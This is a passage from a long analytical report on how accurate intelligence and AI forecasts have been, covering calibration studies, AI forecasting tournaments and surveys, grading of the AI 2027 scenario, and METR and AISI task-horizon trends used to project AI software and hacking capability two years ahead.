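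NCSC's analysts produce their assessments in a similar way to the Canadian analysts, so they are more likely to be underconfident than overconfident. However, NCSC's clearest mistake, about which attackers would benefit from AI, was overconfident. An NCSC estimate of 30% should be nearer 13% if its analysts are underconfident like the Canadians, or nearer 40% if they are overconfident like Friedman's officials. Too few judgements have been scored to tell which correction to apply, so it is safest to take NCSC's probabilities roughly as stated.

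Friedman's results may be more useful as a warning about the people who read assessments. A minister who reads "highly likely" and judges intuitively what will follow is in much the same position as the officials Friedman surveyed.

### How accuracy changes with distance

Officials defended the two-year period for malicious risks partly by saying they were less certain about later years. Over shorter periods, though, Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in discrimination or underconfidence between Canadian forecasts that came due within six months and those that took from six months to about a year.

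In his earlier study of political experts, Tetlock collected forecasts for one, three and five years ahead. Specialists and well-informed outsiders were both less accurate the further ahead they forecast, but how quickly their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and what they were forecasting. Specialists also struggled to beat a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue.

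Very few studies look further ahead, because researchers must wait years for the results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. The table gives the participants' Brier scores beside those of a rule that always predicts no change. That rule's score equals the share of cases in which change occurred.

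| Subject | Years ahead | Always predicting no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border change | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border change | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the forecasters' error scores rose between 5 and 25 years, partly because the task gets harder for any method. Few countries change their nuclear status in five years, so anyone who puts the chance of change near zero scores well, but more countries change over 25 years. On proliferation, the experts scored much better than the no-change rule at 10 years (0.03 compared with 0.10) and still substantially better at 25. On borders, forecasters' error was about 40% lower than the rule's at five years and 35%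 lower at 25. Their skill declined over longer horizons, but much more slowly than the raw scores suggest.

The forecast horizon also affected the two subjects differently. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, measures how well forecasters told events from non-events, regardless of how many events occurred. For proliferation at 25 years, it reports 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. A value of 0.97 means that, given one country that had gone nuclear and one that hadn't, the specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so 97% of the time. The best value for border change was 0.86, at five years, which is lower than either group's value for proliferation at 25 years.

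Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts understand the engineering principles behind building a bomb but have no equally sound theory of when borders move. If so, the subject of a forecast can matter more than how far ahead it reaches, and a single two-year limit for all malicious threats would be too short for some and perhaps too long for others.

The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them proliferation experts, and 34 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers picked subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a chance. They concede that any success came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

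One of their findings applies directly to extending a forecast. If the risk is constant, the chance of at least one event in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Here f is the chance in a single period. Forecasters who gave an event a chance of 10% or more within five years mostly raised their 10- and 25-year estimates by less than this formula requires. By the formula, a 30% chance over two years becomes about 59% over five. If NCSC had to give a five-year figure alongside its "unlikely", its analysts might well put it closer to 40%, and ministers would then underestimate the longer-term danger.

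### Technology forecasts and the problem of timing

Technology forecasts are closer in subject to AI threats, but researchers score them differently. Most name a year in which something will happen, and researchers measure how far off that year was. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

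*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of forecasts of 11 years or more. A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. The success rate fell even though this rule gives long forecasts more leeway. A two-year forecast has to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast can be six years out. Success rates were about the same for forecasts of one to five years and of six to ten, so these results don't show that forecasts suddenly become unreliable after two years.

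Fye and colleagues found that events arrived later than predicted about as often as they arrived earlier. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, NCSC can't fix its timing by always moving its dates forward or back. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others before anyone could score them, but they were about as successful.

Government assessments rely heavily on expert judgement. However, a 2012 study by Carie Mullins for the US defence department found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, according to a second-hand account in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). But a trend line can predict a technology's progress without showing who will use it.

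Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in longer-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sources published or written in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

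Kott and Perconti's 0.76 does not contradict the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, because the tests were very different. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed in any developed country by 2020, so a device that appeared 15 years early was a complete success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Forecasters seem to be fairly good at naming technologies that will exist eventually but poor at saying when, and a two-year threat assessment depends mostly on timing.

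The score of 0.76 is also generous for other reasons. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" and excluded statements too vague to assess. They also scored the forecasts by 2018, so some ratings might have changed by the target date of 2020. A more serious limitation is that they didn't count misses, meaning important technologies that nobody in the sample predicted. An agency could therefore score well by their method and still fail to warn of the most damaging attack. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that a miss can be as serious as a false prediction.

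Older forecasts were also more accurate for information technology. Albright, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications were correct. Albright thought forecasters did better in these fields because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling, which gave them a trend to follow.

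### Whether these records apply to AI threats

The political studies may make AI forecasting look easier than it is. For many political questions, the safe forecast is that things will stay as they are. One Canadian forecast, for example, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes don't separate questions like this from questions about change, so it is hard to know how much stability raised the analysts' scores. The follow-up study found no evidence that easy topics explained their success, but even a difficult question can concern a subject that changes slowly.

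Always predicting "no change" works poorly for AI. Apart from the disputed claim about capable attackers, four of the British judgements could be scored. Two events that the analysts called unlikely did not happen, and two changes that they expected did. Predicting no change each time would have been right twice and wrong twice, for a Brier score of 0.50, compared with about 0.05 for the analysts. This is a weak test, though, because predicting that AI tools would keep spreading would also have got the two changes right. Analysts of a fast-moving technology need to beat a forecast that the trend will continue, which is harder than beating "no change".

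When change is fast, next year's risk is also less likely to resemble this year's. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the frequency of events jumps suddenly. They suggest that the best forecasters may lose the most accuracy, because they stayed closest to the formula for a constant risk, which works well in stable periods. This is still a hypothesis, and their study did not test it on a technology improving as quickly as AI.

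Forecasters who underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe can also get better accuracy scores when it doesn't happen. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better, but that doesn't show they estimated the risk better. Had there been a war, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

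Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for dangers of this kind because it penalizes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophic AI-enabled attack occurred, an analyst who had given it a 30% chance would score 1.2 and one who had given it 3% would score 3.5, almost three times as bad. The second analyst's Brier score would be only about twice as bad as the first's.

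There are also reasons to expect AI forecasts to be more accurate. AI is an information technology with sustained trends, the type of subject in which past forecasters did best, and analysts see new test results every few months, which is feedback that proliferation experts never had. But these advantages apply to AI's capabilities, which are only part of a threat forecast. Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology was ready and deliberately left out whether anyone had used it, because use depends on political and military circumstances. NCSC has to forecast both readiness and use. Analysts will probably do better on what AI can do than on what attackers will do with it, although NCSC's own record, which includes mistakes of both kinds, doesn't clearly fit this pattern.

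The forecast horizons don't match exactly either. The Canadian forecasts stop at about a year, Tetlock's political experts looked one, three or five years ahead, and the technology results group one to five years together. Estimating the accuracy of two-year AI threat forecasts means interpolating between these results, which cover different subjects and use different scoring methods, so any figure would be little better than a guess.

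Published judgements are also a selected sample, so their accuracy may differ from that of an agency's full set of forecasts. An agency may publish the judgements it is most confident in, which would make its record look better, or the most alarming ones, to persuade organisations to improve their security, which could make its record look worse. The Canadian finding that key judgements were as accurate as the rest suggests that prominence alone doesn't distort the record much. However, those judgements appeared in intelligence reports for policymakers, not in public warnings.

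Vague wording also affects which forecasts can be scored, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* identifies it as a major obstacle to scoring old ones. About 65% of the unconditional Canadian forecasts were clear enough to enter the main analysis, compared with five of the 11 British AI judgements. Open Philanthropy also notes that even a precise forecast may be uncheckable if the necessary information is secret or hard to find. Both problems affect forecasts of cyber attacks by states.

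Intelligence agencies seldom track the accuracy of their own forecasts, according to Mandel and Barnes. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that tracking it is more practical than most people assume. For example, analysts in the Canadian division recorded numerical probabilities internally and left them out of the finished reports. NCSC could do the same for every AI judgement, including those it never publishes. After a few years, it would know whether the events it calls "unlikely" happen 13%, 30% or 40% of the time.

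## How well experts and forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasts about AI are a better guide to the reliability of AI threat assessments than forecasts about borders or governments, and since 2022 enough of them have reached their target dates to compare with results. In the first large exercise, experts and practised forecasters both badly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve. Later forecasts have been closer on average, and some have predicted faster progress than occurred.

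### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. They answered 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's mid-2025 review, covers the 38 that had resolved by then.

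Three of the resolved questions asked how well AI would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH consists of competition mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

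| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad is a "remote chance" on the British probability yardstick. An agency that asked them in 2022 would have told ministers they could largely ignore an event that happened three years later.

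The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both of these technologies, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

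Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the experts on AI. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

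### The current expert panel

In June 2025, the institute began surveying a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The panel's clearest miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

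The size of this miss is uncertain. According to a reader's comment under the post, the score rested on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in 20 by luck, and a lucky score is more likely here because the question counts the best result from any model. The same reader said that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved two more problems than those models combined.

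In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was close to the expert median with more than seven months left. The result exceeded only the public's median. Some panellists may have answered after seeing it, so the forecasts may have been lower at first.

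The experts' answers also seem hard to reconcile. The task horizon would have to double in about seven months to reach 3.4 hours by December. Yet the median expert saw an even chance that AI would take until 2030 to reach eight hours, only a little more than one further doubling. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they had not compared their two answers. An analyst with both forecasts could have asked them which explanation was right.

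Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, and ended up close to the experts.

Later surveys have not yet added results on AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers May and June 2026 and includes a forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which is close to NCSC's subject. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2028, the median expert predicted $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the same growth over the next three years would take them to about $43 billion, midway between the two forecasts. The experts therefore expected losses to grow more slowly than in the recent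 past if AI progress is slow. The institute's next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt only with benefits.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives a fuller picture of forecasts about one year ahead, because nearly all its questions could be checked at about the same time. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

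| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
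| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest benchmark error was on hacking, the subject that matters most to a cyber agency. Epoch AI read some participants' reasons and found that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. They were partly predicting what companies would announce rather than what the models could do.

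Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it about 81% of the time on average, which is excellent calibration, although the figure for hacking was only 70%. For revenue, the ranges contained the answer 58% of the time. Fewer than half of the participants gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

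The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cyber security, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the low forecast on the last question, and other expert forecasts of biological risk have also been too low.

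### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented error in the other direction is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. They described, with dates and numbers, how AI might go from useful assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so the dates were a serious guess, though the details were only one way events might go.

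In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 that it had made in *AI 2027*. For each quantity, it compared the actual change with the predicted change. According to its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, developments expected to take 24 months would take about 37.

They missed by a wide margin on SWE-bench Verified, where they had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted, and they judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. One of those was that AI trained to write code and browse the web would also be good at hacking.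 They concluded that models had become very good at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how well the models hacked alone.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The graph they had published for task horizons contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model's corrected trajectory but only 0.66 times as fast as the published one. The second figure is the fairer grade because it compares progress with the forecast that readers saw.

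*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's regrade in the summer of 2026, raised the estimate to 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the graders also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for tracking how fast AI is moving today, but it makes the two estimates a poor measure of whether the group's forecasts have become more accurate.

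In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of each year to 2026, and his predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades seven of nine statements about 2022 as entirely correct, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The share graded entirely wrong was about a tenth for 2022 and 2023 and nearly a third for 2024. The samples are small and later statements may have been bolder, but there is little other direct evidence on how the accuracy of AI forecasts changes over one to three years.

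Bolder public predictions have done worse. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the first as mostly false and the second as false. People remember and collect predictions like these because they are extreme, so these failures are weak evidence of how well the typical expert predicts.

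On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the community's expected date for "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes a fixed set of varied tests, was later in July 2026 than in August 2025. The earlier date was not necessarily a mistake, because a shift of up to about 11 months could reflect only the passage of time. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening each month, their median date moves one month later for every month in which it does not happen. The members who answer also change. The question has not resolved, so nobody can yet score either date.

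### Better at tests than in use?

One popular summary of these results is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do in tests and overestimate what it does in the world. Epoch AI quotes a similar claim by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

The first half holds for the 2022 tournament and, with some doubt about the sample, for the panel's programming forecast, but not in general. People who already expected rapid progress were close to right about benchmarks in 2025, and both they and the *AI 2027* team overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

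The second half does not hold for revenue. Participants in the 2025 survey forecast about half of what the three companies earned, even though they were more confident in fast progress than most people. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Even with an up-to-date starting value of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion.

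Survey participants overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's main problem, more than three times the true figure. The *AI 2027* graders called public salience their biggest predictive error. These findings are not independent, because the AI Futures Project helped write up the survey and used a similar poll question.

One forecaster's predictions for 2026 suggest a narrower version of the pattern. In January, the forecaster listed five tasks they gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones they gave about a 20% chance. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. They were nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether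 they could manage a child's birthday party. Progress was fastest where a computer could check the answer and slowest where the task involved other people, budgets and changing plans.

The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than predicted, but the stated probabilities imply a smaller speed-up. They add up to an expected five tasks achieved by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes are spread evenly. By then, three had been achieved or probably achieved, and a fourth, writing a paper for a leading mathematics journal, was disputed.

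AI's real-world effects are too varied for forecasts of them to all err in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated how fast companies would buy AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. A cyber attack resembles both the hacking benchmark, on which forecasters underestimated AI's score, and the messy projects that AI still struggles with. So an analyst can't tell from these past errors whether a forecast of attacks will be too high or too low.

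### Bias, or a few linked surprises

The tournament's four AI results are strong evidence of bias only if they were largely independent of one another. If each probability in the table is the chance the superforecasters gave of AI doing at least as well as it did, all four results fell in the top fifth of the range they expected. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result that high about one time in five. Four out of four would happen by chance about once in 600 tries if the questions were independent, but once in five if all four depended on a single development.

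The four results were partly independent, but they were probably closer to one event than to four separate ones. Scores rose in all four cases because companies spent far more on large language models and found better ways to train them. Anyone who failed to foresee that in 2022 would have been wrong on every question. This also affects the comparison between the two groups. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results favours the experts by about 65 to one, but if the results were one event, the evidence favours the experts by only two or three to one.

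Early results are biased towards revealing forecasts that were too low. When a question asks for the best score by a certain date, a single good result can show at any time that a forecast was too low, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until that date. The panel's misses on programming and task horizons were found this way. Forecasts on other questions may turn out to be too high, but those errors will only be known later. The 2025 survey avoids this problem and also has the most balanced errors.

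Many forecasts don't resolve even when their period is nearly over. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. After two years, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page lists 69 graded one-year forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate could be very good or very poor, depending on how probable the forecasters thought each event was.

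The safest conclusion is that forecasters in 2022 missed one very large acceleration in AI progress. It is uncertain whether experts still underestimate progress on average, and the answer seems to depend on which experts one asks.

### Consulting experts about AI

An NCSC analyst who wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years will learn more by asking experts for the whole range of their forecasts than by adding a fixed correction to what they say. A correction based on either the tournament or *AI 2027* would have made the other's forecasts worse. In 2022, the experts gave at least a 20% chance to three of the four AI results that later surprised people. Their median forecasts missed all four, but an analyst who asked what had a one-in-five chance of happening would have been warned about three.

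The analyst should also ask many people, use the median, and compare it with a simple trend. If the two differ, as they did for the panel's answers on eight-hour tasks, the experts should be able to explain why they expect the trend to change. The analyst should also give them current figures, because an out-of-date starting value skews the forecast.

Government has an advantage over the people in these surveys because NCSC's analysts can ask experts to forecast AISI's own test results, which don't depend on what a company chooses to announce.

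Experts chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions are not necessarily better at judging extreme dangers. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. People who study attackers are better suited to answer questions about who would use a model and for what.

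## Extending measured capability trends two years ahead

The obvious trend to compare with experts' forecasts is the growth of task horizons, which METR measures for software work and AISI for hacking. If this growth continues, AI systems will be far better at cyber attacks in two years, but the size of the improvement is much less clear. Estimates that METR and AISI made between November 2025 and February 2026 imply that task horizons will grow between eightfold and three hundredfold in that time.

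### How evaluators estimate a task horizon

Evaluators begin by working out how long each task in a set would take a skilled person. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. AISI's tasks test narrow hacking skills, such as exploiting a flawed website. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

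The evaluators then run a model on the tasks, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve to the results. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the curve slopes downwards. A standard choice is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and b is the steepness of the curve. The 50% task horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% task horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter. If b is 1, a model with a 50% task horizon of four hours has an 80% task horizon of one hour. If b is 0.5, success falls more gradually with task length, and the 80% task horizon is only 15 minutes.

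AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). AISI keeps the budget low so that it can compare models. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task horizon.

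### From a trend to a projection

To find a doubling time, evaluators plot the task horizon of the best model at each date and fit an exponential curve, which assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the best task horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. Extending the curve takes one formula:

growth = 2^(H/d)

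H is the forecast horizon and d is the doubling time, in the same units. The table shows how many times longer the task horizon becomes for each of three doubling times.

| Forecast horizon | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times | 64 times |

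In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, those three months of new data raised the two-year projection about fourfold, from about two hours to about nine.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also used METR's software results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it. The similar results on two sets of tasks are reassuring, but AISI and METR tested many of the same models, so an unusual run of releases would have affected both.

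AISI checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any single model. When it removed one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That seems stable, but over two years a doubling time of 4.1 months gives 58-fold growth, while 5.0 months gives 28-fold.

### Choosing the starting date and the tasks

Evaluators also have to decide how far back the trend should start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates. The last column of the table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% task horizon of 5.3 hours, counting a working week as 40 hours.

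| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Opus 4.5's task horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | Just under 2 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | About 6 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300 times | About 40 working weeks |

Forecasters who measure a trend over a longer period have more models to work with and are less likely to mistake a short burst for a lasting trend. But companies changed how they train models in late 2024, when they began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, so results from 2019 may be of little use in predicting how these newer models will improve.

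*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster growth is temporary. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as total computing power, so the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

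There was no sign of this slowdown by late 2026. On 20 November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which recounts press coverage, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5. In that time, the three trends in the table would have raised the task horizon from 5.3 hours to about 14, 23 and 45 hours, so a 40-hour week is closest to the fastest trend.

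The longest trend had also misled people who knew the data well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that this trend implied a task horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after the researcher made their own forecasts for software engineering, those forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

This is only a rough test of the three trends because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which alone can change the estimates. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which nearly triples a two-year projection. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

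Long tasks are the weakest part of both organisations' data. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Its 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12, and in May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure how far beyond that level the model's ability extended.

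### Reliability and ordinary work

A model that succeeds half the time may be enough for a criminal who can try thousands of targets, but a spy who has one chance before the defenders notice needs something more reliable. The 50% and 80% task horizons grow at the same rate only if the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape. AISI's curve apparently did in November 2025, when AISI found the same eight-month doubling time for both horizons.

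OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work suggest that the trend in AI capability can change shape. Between March and autumn 2026, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

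Fitting a logistic curve to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups, puts the 50% task horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in autumn, so it doubles every five or six months. The 80% task horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are very little data, and the 80% point lies well outside both, but the calculation shows how the same results can support claims of both fast and slow progress.

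Naam relies on the 80% figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, because real work is messier than test problems. The internal horizon is certainly much shorter, at roughly two hours in the calculation above, compared with about a week for Astra in METR's tests.

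The growth rate is harder to judge from OpenAI's data. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* includes the company's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates would understate the progress.

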